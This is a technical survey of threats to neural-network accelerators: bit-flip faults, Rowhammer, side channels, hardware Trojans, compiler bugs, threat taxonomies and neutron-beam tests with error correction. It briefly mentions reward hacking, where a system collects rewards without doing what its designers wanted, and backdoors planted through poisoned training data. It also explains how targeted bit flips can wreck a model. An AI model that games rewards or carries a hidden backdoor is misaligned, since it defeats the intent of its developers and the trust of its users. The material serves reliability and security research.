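# Threats to neural-network accelerators, classified by intent and by source

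## What a neural-network accelerator is and what can go wrong with it

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula whose constants, the weights, come from training. Inference, which means running a trained network on a new input, consists mostly of multiplication and addition. *Special Session* (Kundu, Basu and colleagues, 2021), a study of the reliability of AI hardware, reports that classifying one image takes 416,520 multiplications in LeNet-5, a small early network, and about 3.7 billion in ResNet-50, a common image classifier. An accelerator is hardware built or configured to do this arithmetic fast. Accelerators include graphics processors (GPUs), field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture), and dedicated chips or blocks such as neural processing units (NPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

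Accelerators vary widely in size and run in phones, cars and cameras as well as data centres. They contain multiply-accumulate units, circuits that multiply a weight by an input and add the product to a running sum. NVIDIA's *NVDLA Primer*, which describes an open design for embedded devices, estimates that a version with 32 of these units draws 17 milliwatts on average and processes 3.6 images a second with ResNet-50, and that a version with 2,048 units draws 291 milliwatts and processes 269 images a second. Google's TPU has 65,536 units in a 256-by-256 grid, according to *Tools and Methodologies for System-Level Design* (2025). Accelerators of any size can produce wrong results or leak secrets, either by accident or because someone intends it.

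### One inference, step by step

The Ethos-U85, an NPU that the chip designer Arm licenses to makers of embedded devices, is typical. According to Arm (2025), a network is first prepared on a developer's computer. A quantization tool converts the trained weights into integers of eight bits or fewer, which need less memory and simpler circuits than the 32-bit numbers common in training. A compiler then translates the network into a command stream, the list of steps the accelerator will carry out, and compresses and reorders the weights. The result goes into memory that the accelerator can reach, often DRAM (the main memory of most computers) or flash on a separate chip.

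The device's host processor, an ordinary microcontroller or application processor, runs the application. It operates the accelerator through a driver, software that writes the address of the command stream into the accelerator's control registers and starts the job. The accelerator then works through the stream on its own. Its memory controller fetches commands, weights and input data over the bus, the set of wires between memory and chip, and places them in small, fast buffers next to the arithmetic circuits.

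These buffers exist because fetching data takes longer than computing with it. *An End-to-End DNN Inference Framework for the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic MPSoC* (2025) reports that one layer took 323 microseconds on the SpiNNaker2 chip, including 192 to load the weights from DRAM and 29 for the multiplication. A buffer that is too small increases memory traffic. If NVIDIA's design can hold only a quarter of a layer's weights, it has to read the input four times, which turns 10 megabytes of traffic into 40. The weights of an embedded network are therefore outside the chip most of the time and repeatedly cross an exposed bus.

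Next comes the array of multiply-accumulate units. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, give the formula for a typical 8-bit design. Each output of a layer is

y = b + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where the a's are 8-bit inputs, the w's are 8-bit weights and b is a constant called the bias. The running sum needs a wider register, 32 bits here, because the total of many products would overflow a narrow one. The hardware then scales the sum back to eight bits. It shifts the number to the right, which drops the lowest bits, rounds it, and clips anything beyond the 8-bit range of −128 to 127. Last, the activation function bends the result. The most common one, ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero.

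The outputs go back to memory and serve as inputs to the next layer. After the last layer, the accelerator writes the answer to the address the driver chose and sends the host an interrupt to signal that the job is done.

### What there is to protect

*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks and defences, sorts the possible losses under the standard headings of computer security. One heading, confidentiality, covers the weights and the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers), which a developer may have used a lot of data and computing power to obtain. It also covers users' inputs, such as medical readings. In accelerators for language models, these inputs include the user's prompts, which the hardware keeps in a working cache during a conversation. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) lists the prompts among the assets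 to protect.

Integrity means that the output is the one the network should have given. A wrong result that the system does not detect is called silent data corruption, and it is critical if it changes the network's decision. Availability means that the output arrives on time. An attacker can slow the accelerator, halt it or drain its battery, and in a car a late output may do as much harm as a wrong one.

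Much of hardware security was developed for cryptographic chips, and its methods only partly apply to neural-network accelerators. Tajik and Ganji (2020), in *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks*, point out that a cryptographic chip usually has one asset, its secret key, while the algorithm may be public. A key with a few wrong bits is useless to a thief. With a neural network, the structure is secret as well as the weights, and a thief who recovers the weights imprecisely can still end up with a copy that gives the same answers.

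A key also has only 128 or 256 bits, whereas ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million parameters, or about 205 million bits at eight bits each. Lee and colleagues judge it impractical to recover all of these from a working accelerator, especially because many units compute at once and obscure each other's signals. Attackers therefore tend to target the architecture or the class of a user's input, which in a medical device can amount to a diagnosis. They have time to do this when the hardware is embedded. As Tajik and Ganji note, anyone who buys a car can study the accelerator inside it for as long as they like.

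One wrong bit in a cryptographic key spoils every operation that uses the key, whereas one in a neural network usually has no noticeable effect but occasionally wrecks the whole model. The effect depends largely on what the bit represents.

### Two bit flips by hand

Most hardware stores signed integers in two's complement, in which the bits of an 8-bit number are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. An 8-bit weight of +5 is therefore stored as 00000101, since 4 + 1 = 5. If the lowest bit flips, the pattern becomes 00000100 and the weight is 4. If the top bit flips, the pattern becomes 10000101 and the weight is −128 + 4 + 1 = −123.

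Suppose that this weight meets an input of 16, that the other terms of the sum come to 920, and that the hardware scales by dividing by 8:

| Weight | Sum | After scaling and clipping | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 920 + 80 = 1,000 | 125 | 125 |
| 4 (lowest bit flipped) | 920 + 64 = 984 | 123 | 123 |
| −123 (top bit flipped) | 920 − 1,968 = −1,048 | −128 (clipped from −131) | 0 |

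One flip changes the output by less than two per cent, and the other reduces it to zero. The damage is still bounded, because a single flip can change an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps and clipping limits the error that a wrong sum can pass on.

A 32-bit floating-point number has no such ceiling. It consists of one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, and its value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa / 2^23)

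The number 0.5 equals 2^−1, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110, and its mantissa is zero. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit turns 0.5 into about 0.50000006, and flipping the highest gives 0.75. But flipping the top exponent bit changes the stored exponent to 11111110, or 254, and the value to 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. In general, as *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) shows, flipping exponent bit j (counting from zero) multiplies or divides the number by 2 to the power 2^j. For the top bit, j is 7 and the factor is 2^128.

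Ordinary weights are exposed to this change because any weight smaller than 2 in size has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit can only make the weight larger. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in image classifiers and counted the flips that made a classifier lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. In one version of AlexNet, they found 1,185,964 damaging flips from 0 to 1 and none from 1 to 0. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) repeats the analysis and traces more than nine in ten of the damaging flips in two small networks to the top exponent bit.

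Measurements on physical hardware fit the arithmetic. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) reports that a single electromagnetic pulse increased the range of stored 32-bit floating-point weights by a factor of about 10^39 and turned a little over one per cent of them into invalid numbers. Weights stored as 8-bit or 4-bit integers stayed within the bounds of their format after a single pulse.

### Why most flips do little and a few do great harm

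Most bits in a number contribute little to its value. A flip in a low bit slightly changes one term in a sum of hundreds or thousands, and the scaling step may then remove the difference. Clipping limits large errors, ReLU removes errors in values that end up negative, and later layers often produce the same decision from slightly different numbers.

Jonckers and colleagues measured how much of this masking takes place inside the chip. They simulated the circuits of an 8-bit accelerator, flipped one bit in a random register at a random moment, and compared the answer with a fault-free run. Flips in the 8-bit registers of the arithmetic array rarely changed the classification. Flips in the 32-bit accumulator, which holds the running sum, changed it in up to about 25 per cent of cases for a simple three-layer network that reads handwritten digits. The figure fell to about 2.5 per cent for LeNet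 on the same digits. It rose to as much as 30 per cent for LeNet on colour photographs, which the network classified much less accurately even without faults. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the fall to redundancy and the rise to thin margins, which is plausible, but three networks are too few to separate the two causes.

The effect of an error also depends on how long it lasts. A flipped bit in a register soon disappears when a new value overwrites it, but a flipped bit in a weight stored in memory remains until the system reloads the model. Lee and colleagues stress that inference hardware does not normally update its weights, so the error can affect every later request. Error-correcting codes partly address this problem by storing extra bits that let memory repair a single flip.

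A random bit flip is unlikely to do harm, though harmful flips are easy to find. Hong and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the parameters in a typical floating-point classifier have at least one bit whose flip lowers accuracy by more than a tenth. For VGG16, a large image classifier, the share is 42.1 per cent. But each parameter has 32 bits, and if only the top exponent bit is dangerous, a random flip does this damage about 1.3 per cent of the time (42.1 divided by 32). Hong and colleagues call this estimate conservative because it ignores the other bits.

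Quantization further lowers the odds that a random flip does harm, but weak spots remain. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, examined networks whose weights use eight bits but whose biases, as is customary, keep a wider format. In ResNet18, one random flip among the 8-bit weights lowered accuracy by a median of zero percentage points, compared with 75 for one among the few wide numbers. Random flips look so harmless because the 8-bit weights make up as much as 99.8 per cent of the parameter bits in the image networks they tested. Together with the accumulator result, this suggests a rough rule that the danger in 8-bit accelerators lies in the numbers the design still keeps wide.

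The damage from a flipped bit also depends on where the weight sits in the network. Hong and colleagues had reasoned that flipping a sign bit could do no severe damage, because it changes a typical weight by at most two. That holds up well for random weights. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, flipped up to 100,000 random sign bits in image classifiers, and many of the networks showed no consistent loss. But two well-chosen sign flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 99.8 per cent. The critical weights tend to be large ones in the early layers, which detect edges and other simple features, so errors there carry through to every later layer.

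### Two questions, four groups

A stray neutron, a worn memory cell, a laser or a hostile program can each flip the same bit and turn +5 into −123, and the flipped bit alone does not reveal which one caused it. The classification therefore separates threats by whether someone intended the harm and whether it came through hardware or software.

Intent matters because accidental bit flips are more or less random and mostly harmless, whereas an attacker who knows the network can aim for the few that do harm. A designer who has shown that a chip survives a million random errors therefore still knows little about whether it would survive two deliberate ones.

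The route matters because it determines who can cause the harm and where a defence must be placed. On the hardware side, Kundu and colleagues list neutrons from cosmic radiation, ageing circuits and noise in the supply voltage as accidental causes of wrong bits. Deliberate interference uses the same physics. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) examines how that commercial accelerator responds to single electromagnetic pulses. On the software side, NVIDIA's compiler converts models to lower precision and assigns memory to the weights, and a mistake in either step would reach every device that runs the compiled model. An attacker may need no access beyond the normal input. Lee and colleagues cite work in which adding a small amount of noise to the input completely changed the prediction.

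| | Through hardware | Through software |
|---|---|---|
| **Unintended** | A neutron flips a bit in a stored weight | A compiler error gives the network wrong weights |
| **Intended** | An attacker aims an electromagnetic pulse at the chip | An attacker feeds the network an input crafted to mislead it |

The same classification by intent and source applies to leaks, which expose information without corrupting any bits. For example, inferring a network's architecture from the chip's power use is an intentional threat through hardware.

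Some attacks are hard to classify as hardware or software. In Rowhammer, for example, a program reads neighbouring rows of memory so often that bits flip in the row between them. The damage is electrical, but the attacker needs only software, so a classification by route counts it as a software attack. Other schemes use different criteria; Lee and colleagues, for instance, divide attacks by the part of the hardware that an attacker can reach.

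Designers also disagree about which attack routes they have to guard. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) adopts the common assumption that the chip is safe but an attacker may control everything outside it, including the memory and bus. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* instead assumes that someone may have tampered with the accelerator itself during design or manufacture. Arm assumes that any host software with permission to use the Ethos-U85 is trustworthy, and leaves it to the device maker to protect the memory. That is reasonable for a component supplier, but it leaves a large gap if the host is compromised. Lee and colleagues warn that an attacker with full control of the host processor can potentially read the data it sends to the accelerator without attacking the accelerator.

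## How published classifications sort the threats

Sorting threats by intent and route is one proposal among many. Other schemes sort by the attacker's goal, by the access an attack needs, or by which parts of a system its designer can trust, and they often disagree about the same event. Five events bring out the differences:

- A neutron from cosmic radiation flips a bit in a stored weight.
- A program flips such a bit with Rowhammer.
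- Someone measures an accelerator's power use to infer the architecture of its network.
- Someone at a chip factory adds a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit that does nothing until a trigger activates it.
- A compiler bug gives the network wrong weights.

A good scheme should have one place for each event, and that place should tell a designer something about the defence.

### A scheme for all computers

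The broadest scheme was not written with neural networks in mind. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) wrote *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* to give a common vocabulary to engineers who protect computers from breakdowns and engineers who protect them from intruders. They define a failure as a departure from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of the error. When a neutron hits a weight memory, the strike is the fault, the flipped bit is the error, and any resulting wrong classification is the failure.

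Avižienis and colleagues then sort faults by eight two-way distinctions. A fault can arise during development or use, inside or outside the system, from nature or from people, and in hardware or software. It can be malicious or not, deliberate or not, accidental or due to incompetence, and permanent or temporary. That gives 2^8 = 256 combinations, of which they consider only 31 likely. Many of the rest make no sense. A natural fault, for example, has no objective, intent or level of competence.

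Three of the five events fit easily. The neutron strike is a natural hardware fault from outside the system. The Trojan is a malicious hardware fault from the development phase. The compiler bug leads to a non-malicious development fault. Avižienis and colleagues mention that faulty tools introduce some faults of this kind.

Rowhammer is harder to place because researchers described it only in 2014. It resembles two of the paper's examples. Heating a memory chip with a hairdryer, so that the resulting errors break the software's security, is a malicious hardware fault. Running a script that exploits a programming flaw is a malicious software fault. A Rowhammer attacker also runs a program, but the program causes errors in the memory chip, as the heat does. Rowhammer probably belongs with the hairdryer example, because the paper's physical faults include every fault that affects hardware.

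Power measurement fits the scheme badly because someone who only measures power changes nothing in the system, so the fault causes no error. The scheme does list stealing confidential information among the malicious goals and wire-tapping among the physical means. Avižienis and colleagues admit that, for lack of space, they give confidentiality less attention than it deserves.

Their scheme also distinguishes deliberate acts from malicious ones, though both are often called "intended". A designer who leaves out a protection such as memory encryption to save money acts deliberately but not maliciously. The omission is a vulnerability, which they define as an internal fault that lets an external one do harm. If an attacker later reads weights from the unencrypted memory, only the attacker intended the harm.

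Thirty-one classes are too many for choosing defences, and some of the distinctions serve other purposes. For instance, the distinction between incompetence and bad luck matters for liability, and it may take a board of inquiry or a court to decide which was involved, but a chip needs the same protection in either case.

### Intent as the main division

Some later schemes keep intent and drop most of the other criteria. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones. In the intentional failures, an adversary tries to cause a wrong result, infer private training data or steal the algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". In reward hacking, for example, a system that learns from rewards finds a way to collect them without doing what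 its designers wanted.

This definition excludes both accidents among the five events, the neutron strike and the compiler bug, because each makes the hardware compute with the wrong numbers, so the output is not formally correct. The three attacks count as intentional, but none matches an entry in the list. For instance, model stealing means reconstructing a model from its answers to carefully chosen queries, and the supply-chain entry covers tampering with a model during download, not tampering with a chip. These omissions are understandable in a document for software developers, lawyers and policymakers, but they make the scheme a poor guide to hardware.

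One column of the list is still useful for accelerators. For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues note whether the attacker breaks the usual rules of access, and in seven of the eleven cases the attacker does not. For example, someone who adds misleading noise to an X-ray image submits it as any other user would, so passwords and permissions do not stop the attack.

*Reliability and Security of AI Hardware* (Gnad, Gotthard and colleagues, 2024) applies the division by intent to hardware. It defines reliability as protection from unintended faults and security as protection from intentional threats. The neutron strike and the compiler bug therefore belong to reliability, and Rowhammer, power measurement and the Trojan belong to security.

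Gnad and colleagues cover less than their definitions include. Under reliability they discuss radiation, ageing and other causes of hardware faults, and under security they discuss side channels, the physical by-products of computing that reveal data. Rowhammer is a security problem by their definition, but they put all the methods for studying wrong bits under reliability. A team organised along these lines could easily have nobody responsible for deliberate faults.

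*From bits to atoms*, a 2026 survey of robots and self-driving vehicles by Feng, Zhang and colleagues, starts from the same split but questions it. Safety traditionally deals with random faults and security with deliberate acts, but the consequences are often similar. For example, an attacker's laser pulse or an unlucky reflection can cause the same false reading in a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The survey therefore sorts threats mainly by layer: physical interaction, system software, algorithms and decisions, and cloud services and data. Hardware abnormalities in this scheme can be adversarial or not, so intent is a second property of a threat and no longer separates safety from security.

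### Schemes that start with an attacker

Most security surveys assume an attacker. Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues (2019), in *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks*, place attacks on a grid according to the attacker's goal and the access the attack needs. The goal can be to stop the device from working, obtain a user's data, steal the model or make its output wrong. The lowest level of access is using only the normal inputs and outputs. Next come measurements that software can make, such as response times, then physical measurements near the device, probes on the circuit board, and finally opening the chip. Attacks that open the chip usually need a specialised laboratory and may destroy several devices before one succeeds.

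The access axis is useful because it shows roughly how hard an attack is to carry out, but one attack can fit two categories. Power measurement normally counts as a physical side channel, yet Isakov and colleagues note that differential power analysis, which extracts weights, may require removing the chip's packaging and would then count as invasive. They also discuss Rowhammer under physical side channels, although it changes data instead of measuring it and can be carried out remotely. They exclude Trojans because these attacks take place before deployment.

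The goal axis also has a weakness, because Isakov and colleagues treat denial of service too narrowly. They argue that it applies only to networks whose running time depends on the input, since an ordinary feed-forward network takes the same time for every input. But their own survey later describes attackers who block a device with fake traffic on its memory bus, and Lee and colleagues mention Trojans that drain the battery.

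Lee and colleagues sort threats by what the designer can still trust. In their mildest scenario, the accelerator is safe but the memory and bus outside it are not. In a harsher one, an attacker can also measure or disturb the chip itself. In the worst, someone has altered the design, so the chip may misbehave even if no one disturbs it. Rowhammer belongs to the mildest scenario because it affects external memory. Power measurement belongs to the harsher one, and the Trojan to the worst.

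This scheme gives designers the clearest guidance of those that assume an attacker. Encrypting everything that leaves the chip helps if only the memory and bus are exposed, but does little against someone who measures the chip's power consumption. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* shows that designers still work this way. It treats physical and software attacks on external memory alike and excludes power measurement, electromagnetic measurement and crafted inputs.

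However, whether memory counts as trusted can depend on packaging. Some manufacturers stack memory in the same package as the processor, and some GPU threat models then treat that memory as trusted. The memory holding a model's weights can therefore change from untrusted to trusted even when the data and the attacker stay the same. Lee and colleagues also exclude attacks on the host processor's software, which they treat as a separate layer of vulnerability.

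A third approach is to list attacks by type. *Security of Neural Networks from Hardware Perspective* (Xu, Arafin and Qu, 2021) uses three classes: hardware Trojans, side-channel attacks and fault injection attacks. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) uses four: data manipulation, model manipulation, side channels and physical attacks. The second paper's table, described as a sample, omits Trojans and Rowhammer, though the text mentions both. The table also lists electromagnetic interference separately from fault injection, although the text describes it as one way to inject faults.

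*Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses* (Rahaman, Paria and colleagues, 2026) again uses the categories of fault injection, side channels and Trojans. Other 2026 schemes combine several properties. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), which covers only side channels, sorts them by what leaks, how the attacker measures it, the access needed, the target hardware and the attacker's objective. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026), a survey of chips modelled on biological neurons, separates hardware from software attacks, then sorts them by what the attacker knows and whether the attack is remote or local. Sorting by several properties is probably better than using one long list, because a new attack can be described as a new combination of properties without adding a new class.

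### The five events side by side

The table below shows where each scheme puts the five events. If a source does not discuss an event, the entry follows from the source's definitions.

| Scheme | Neutron strike | Rowhammer | Power measurement | Hardware Trojan | Compiler bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | Natural hardware fault | Malicious hardware fault | Malicious, but causes no error | Malicious development fault | Non-malicious development fault |
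| Siva Kumar and colleagues | No place | Intentional, but not listed | Intentional, but not listed | Intentional, but not listed | No place |
| Isakov and colleagues | No place | Physical side channel | Physical side channel or invasive | Out of scope | No place |
| Xu and colleagues | Fault injection attack | Fault injection attack | Side-channel attack | Hardware Trojan | No clear place |
| Gnad and colleagues | Reliability | Security | Security | Security | Reliability |
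| Lee and colleagues | No place | Off-chip parts | On-chip parts | Altered design | No place |
| Islam and colleagues | No place | Not in the table of classes | Side channel | Not in the table of classes | No place |
| Rahaman and colleagues | No place | Fault injection | Side channel | Hardware Trojan | No place |

Only two of the eight schemes have a clear place for the compiler bug. Someone who used any of the other six as a checklist would have no reason to examine the compiler. Only three schemes have a clear place for the neutron strike. The schemes also disagree most sharply about intent when they classify the strike. Xu and colleagues put it in the same class as Rowhammer, while Gnad and colleagues assign the two to different fields.

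### Can an accident be an attack?

Xu and colleagues discuss soft errors, which are temporary bit flips that leave the circuit undamaged, under the heading of fault injection attacks, even though they explain that soft errors occur naturally and that attackers cause Rowhammer errors on purpose. Some authors go further and call such an accident an "unintended attack".

The phrase is practical because the damage is the same whatever the cause, and so are some of the defences. Xu and colleagues recommend the same measures against soft errors and Rowhammer, such as an extra check bit for each weight and a limit on how large a layer's outputs can become. Engineers also can't tell from a wrong weight what changed it, and a single category lets them start a repair before they know the cause.

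Reliability and security tests also overlap. Reliability engineers inject faults to see how well a design tolerates them, and security researchers do so to see what an attacker could achieve. *AFarePart* (2025), a method for dividing a network's layers among different accelerators, uses the same fault model for natural soft errors and for temporary faults that an attacker causes with voltage disturbances or electromagnetic pulses.

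The main objection is that an attack calls for a different kind of analysis. A designer has to ask what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* criticises studies of individual devices that report noise or robustness without defining any of these. None of this applies to neutrons, so the analysis instead estimates average harm from how often particles flip bits and what share of the flips do damage. Hong and colleagues point out that reliability studies measure expected damage, whereas an adversary looks for the worst case.

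A made-up example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that 100 of the roughly 205 million weight bits in an 8-bit ResNet-50 would each wreck the network if flipped. A random flip hits one of them with a probability of 100 / 205,000,000, or about one in two million. The chance that a test with a million random flips misses all of them is

(1 − 100 / 205,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.61

The design would therefore pass the test more often than not. An attacker who knew the network and could choose which bit to flip would need only one flip. Protecting 99 of the 100 bits would cut the risk from random flips by 99 per cent, but the attacker could still flip the remaining one.

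Attackers also adapt to defences, whereas radiation behaves the same after a designer adds a check bit. Islam and colleagues describe the security of AI hardware as a cat-and-mouse game in which each fix addresses a known attack and a new method then bypasses the fix.

An attacker also cannot cause every fault that occurs by accident. *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), a study of whether hardware faults make private data easier to extract, treats deliberate fault injection as a way to produce some of the deviations that already occur in hardware. It cautions that attackers have more physical control over some deviations than others. A test that covers every natural fault may therefore include faults no attacker could cause and still miss the combination an attacker would choose.

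The phrase does not help with leaks. A chip's power use varies with its data whether or not anyone measures it, and the harm begins when someone misuses the measurements. Meyers (2026), in a thesis on FPGA accelerators, demonstrates attacks that exploit this leakage, but also argues that the leakage helps engineers monitor a device and keep it safe. A deliberately caused fault is not always an attack either. Among their examples of fault injection, Xu and colleagues cite work that lowered the voltage of FPGAs to study the trade-off between power use and reliability.

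Reliability and security engineers have good reason to work together because they deal with the same damage, tests and defences, but they can do so without calling every threat an attack. From here on, "threat" covers both intended and unintended harm, and "attack" means only harm that someone causes on purpose. A neutron strike or a compiler bug is an unintended threat, and so is harm from a designer's honest mistake or misjudged attempt to economise, unless an attacker exploits it.

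### Route, mechanism and part harmed

"Hardware attack" can mean that the attacker gets in through hardware, that the attack works by a physical process, or that it harms a piece of hardware. These meanings agree well enough for most threats, but not for Rowhammer.

| Event | Route | Mechanism | Part harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron strike | Hardware | A particle disturbs a memory cell | Stored weights |
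| Rowhammer | Software | Electrical interference between memory rows | Stored weights |
| Power measurement | Hardware or software | Power use varies with the data | None, but the architecture leaks |
| Hardware Trojan | Hardware | An added circuit | Results, secrets or availability |
| Compiler bug | Software | Faulty translation of the model | Stored weights |

Published descriptions of Rowhammer can differ and still be accurate, because they classify it by different features. Rahaman and colleagues classify it by mechanism, counting it among attacks that exploit physical effects, which they contrast with "software-only threats". Lee and colleagues classify it by the part harmed and group it with attacks on external memory, while noting that it requires no physical access. Hong and colleagues refer to hardware fault attacks in their title, but their text describes Rowhammer as a fault attack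 that software induces.

The part harmed is the least helpful basis for a classification. Three of the five events leave wrong weights in memory, but one requires protection from radiation, another control over which programs may run, and the third better testing of the compiler. Feng and colleagues argue that failures in robots rarely stay in the layer where they begin. In one of their examples, tampered training data plants hidden behaviour in a robot's control model, which then makes the robot move dangerously. Sorting by the part harmed would group this attack with a worn-out motor.

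The mechanism matters more because it determines what kind of repair is possible. If electrical interference flips bits, rewriting the network's code will not make the memory cells more resistant to it. But the mechanism does not show who can carry out the attack. An electromagnetic pulse and Rowhammer can both flip a bit in DRAM, but the pulse requires someone with equipment beside the device, and a locked case may keep that person out. Rowhammer requires only a program that can run on the machine, which a locked case does not prevent.

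From here on, the source of a threat therefore means the route it takes, so Rowhammer remains a software attack. Attaching a probe to measure a chip's power is a hardware attack. But Lee and colleagues describe attackers who read the power through the manufacturer's monitoring interface, or who place a measuring circuit on a cloud FPGA that they share with the victim. Both count as software attacks, because the interface is software and the measuring circuit arrives as a configuration file, even though it becomes a circuit once the FPGA loads it.

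A Trojan's source depends on how the malicious change got into the system, even if its trigger arrives by another route. A circuit that someone added during design or manufacture makes it a hardware attack, whatever triggers it later. According to Xu and colleagues, the trigger may be a signal on an extra pin, a particular input or a sequence of inputs, and anyone who can use the device may be able to supply an input. They also describe software Trojans, usually called backdoors, which an attacker plants in a network's weights through software by tampering with its training data.

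Classifying by source separates attacks that share their physics and some of their defences. For example, an error-correcting code can repair a single flipped bit whether a pulse or a program caused it. A full description therefore gives both the attack category and the source, such as "fault injection through software" for Rowhammer and "fault injection through hardware" for an electromagnetic pulse.

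## Neutron-beam tests of hardware errors

Cosmic rays strike the upper atmosphere and set off showers of particles, including neutrons that reach the ground. A neutron has no electric charge and usually passes through a chip without effect. Occasionally one hits the nucleus of a silicon atom and knocks out charged fragments, which leave a trail of free charge. A memory cell holds its 0 or 1 as a small charge or voltage, and if it collects enough of the trail, the bit flips. The free charge can also make an arithmetic circuit multiply incorrectly. These faults, called soft errors, are the clearest case of an unintended threat from hardware, because nobody's action or mistake causes them.

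### Years of exposure in minutes

Natural neutrons are too rare to test with. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives a natural rate of about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour at sea level, and reports tests in beams of about 3.5 million per square centimetre per second. Such a beam is about 970 million times as intense (3,500,000 × 3,600 / 13), so a minute in it corresponds to about 1,840 years of natural exposure. Most of the evidence comes from two facilities, ChipIR at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England and LANSCE at Los Alamos in the United States, which both produce neutrons with a mix of energies similar to that in the atmosphere.

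During a test, the chip repeatedly runs a network on known inputs, and a program compares each output with a fault-free copy. If the two match, any bits that flipped did not affect the output. If they differ, the run counts as silent data corruption, which is tolerable rather than critical if the network's decision stays the same (for example, if the probability of "dog" falls from 90 to 88 per cent). The run can also crash or hang, which at least reveals that something went wrong.

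Dividing the number of errors by the number of neutrons per square centimetre gives the cross section, which is the effective size of the target that a neutron has to hit to cause an error. The natural rate at sea level follows from it:

errors per billion hours = cross section in cm² × 13 × 10⁹

One FIT ("failure in time") is one error per billion hours. Converting beam measurements to FIT is valid only if errors in the beam occur one at a time, as they do in nature. The 2022 experiments kept the rate below one error per 1,000 runs so that two neutrons would hardly ever cause errors in the same run.

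Simulation is the main alternative to a beam, but it is slow and requires the chip's design. Gnad and colleagues estimate that a detailed simulation of one network layer on a GPU would take up to 10,000 days, and *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used three million simulator-hours to study faults in a data-centre GPU. A beam tests the real chip, including parts the manufacturer has never described, but it does not show where the neutron struck. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) tested an embedded FPGA board with protons instead of neutrons and could not trace how the output errors had spread through the system. According to the paper, its results apply only to that board, one network and ten test images.

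### GPUs with and without error correction

Gnad and colleagues tested NVIDIA's Tesla K40, Quadro P2000 and more recent RTX A2000 GPUs in the neutron beams at ChipIR and LANSCE. The GPUs ran the object detectors YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN, the image classifier ResNet, and several vision transformers, which split an image into patches and weigh each patch against all the others. One aim was to measure how much error-correcting codes (ECC) help.

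An error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to data, each recording whether a certain group of data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. For example, the four data bits 1011 can be checked in three groups: bits 1, 2 and 4; bits 1, 3 and 4; and bits 2, 3 and 4. These groups contain two, three and two 1s, so the check bits are 0, 1 and 0. If a neutron flips bit 3, only the last two groups stop matching their check bits. Bit 3 is the only bit in both of those groups but not the first, so the memory flips it back. Another check bit, covering the whole word, lets the memory detect a double flip but not correct it. Memories commonly add eight check bits to every 64 data bits, which takes an eighth more storage.

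The table compares error rates with ECC on and off. A ratio of 0.2 means ECC cut the rate to a fifth. The first four columns of figures come from Gnad and colleagues, and the last is calculated from them (for Faster R-CNN, 0.1 × 25.0 / 5.5, or about 0.5).

| Network and GPU | Silent corruption, on/off | Crashes, on/off | Critical share, ECC off | Critical share, ECC on | Critical corruption, on/off |
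|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1, K40 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 8.0% | 61.1% | 1.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, K40 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 5.5% | 25.0% | 0.5 |
| ResNet-200, K40 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 8.0% | 15.5% | 0.4 |
| ViT B16-224, A2000 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 7.7% | 2.4% | 0.1 |
| ViT B16-384, A2000 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 8.0% | 3.9% | 0.1 |
| ViT L14-224, A2000 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 37.3% | 10.0% | 0.05 |

ECC removed 60 to 90 per cent of silent corruption but raised the crash rate by 10 to 140 per cent, probably because the memory stops the program when it detects a double bit flip. Without ECC, the program would have continued with wrong data. The trade-off is usually good in a data centre but less clearly so in a car, where the program may stop in the middle of a decision.

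On the K40, the critical share of silent corruption rose, but the total fell so much that the rate of critical errors also fell in five of the six cases, by more than 90 per cent for the largest transformer. The exception was YOLOv1, where the rate appeared to rise by half. This seems more likely to be chance than harm from ECC, because the ratios have only one significant digit and beam experiments often yield few critical errors.

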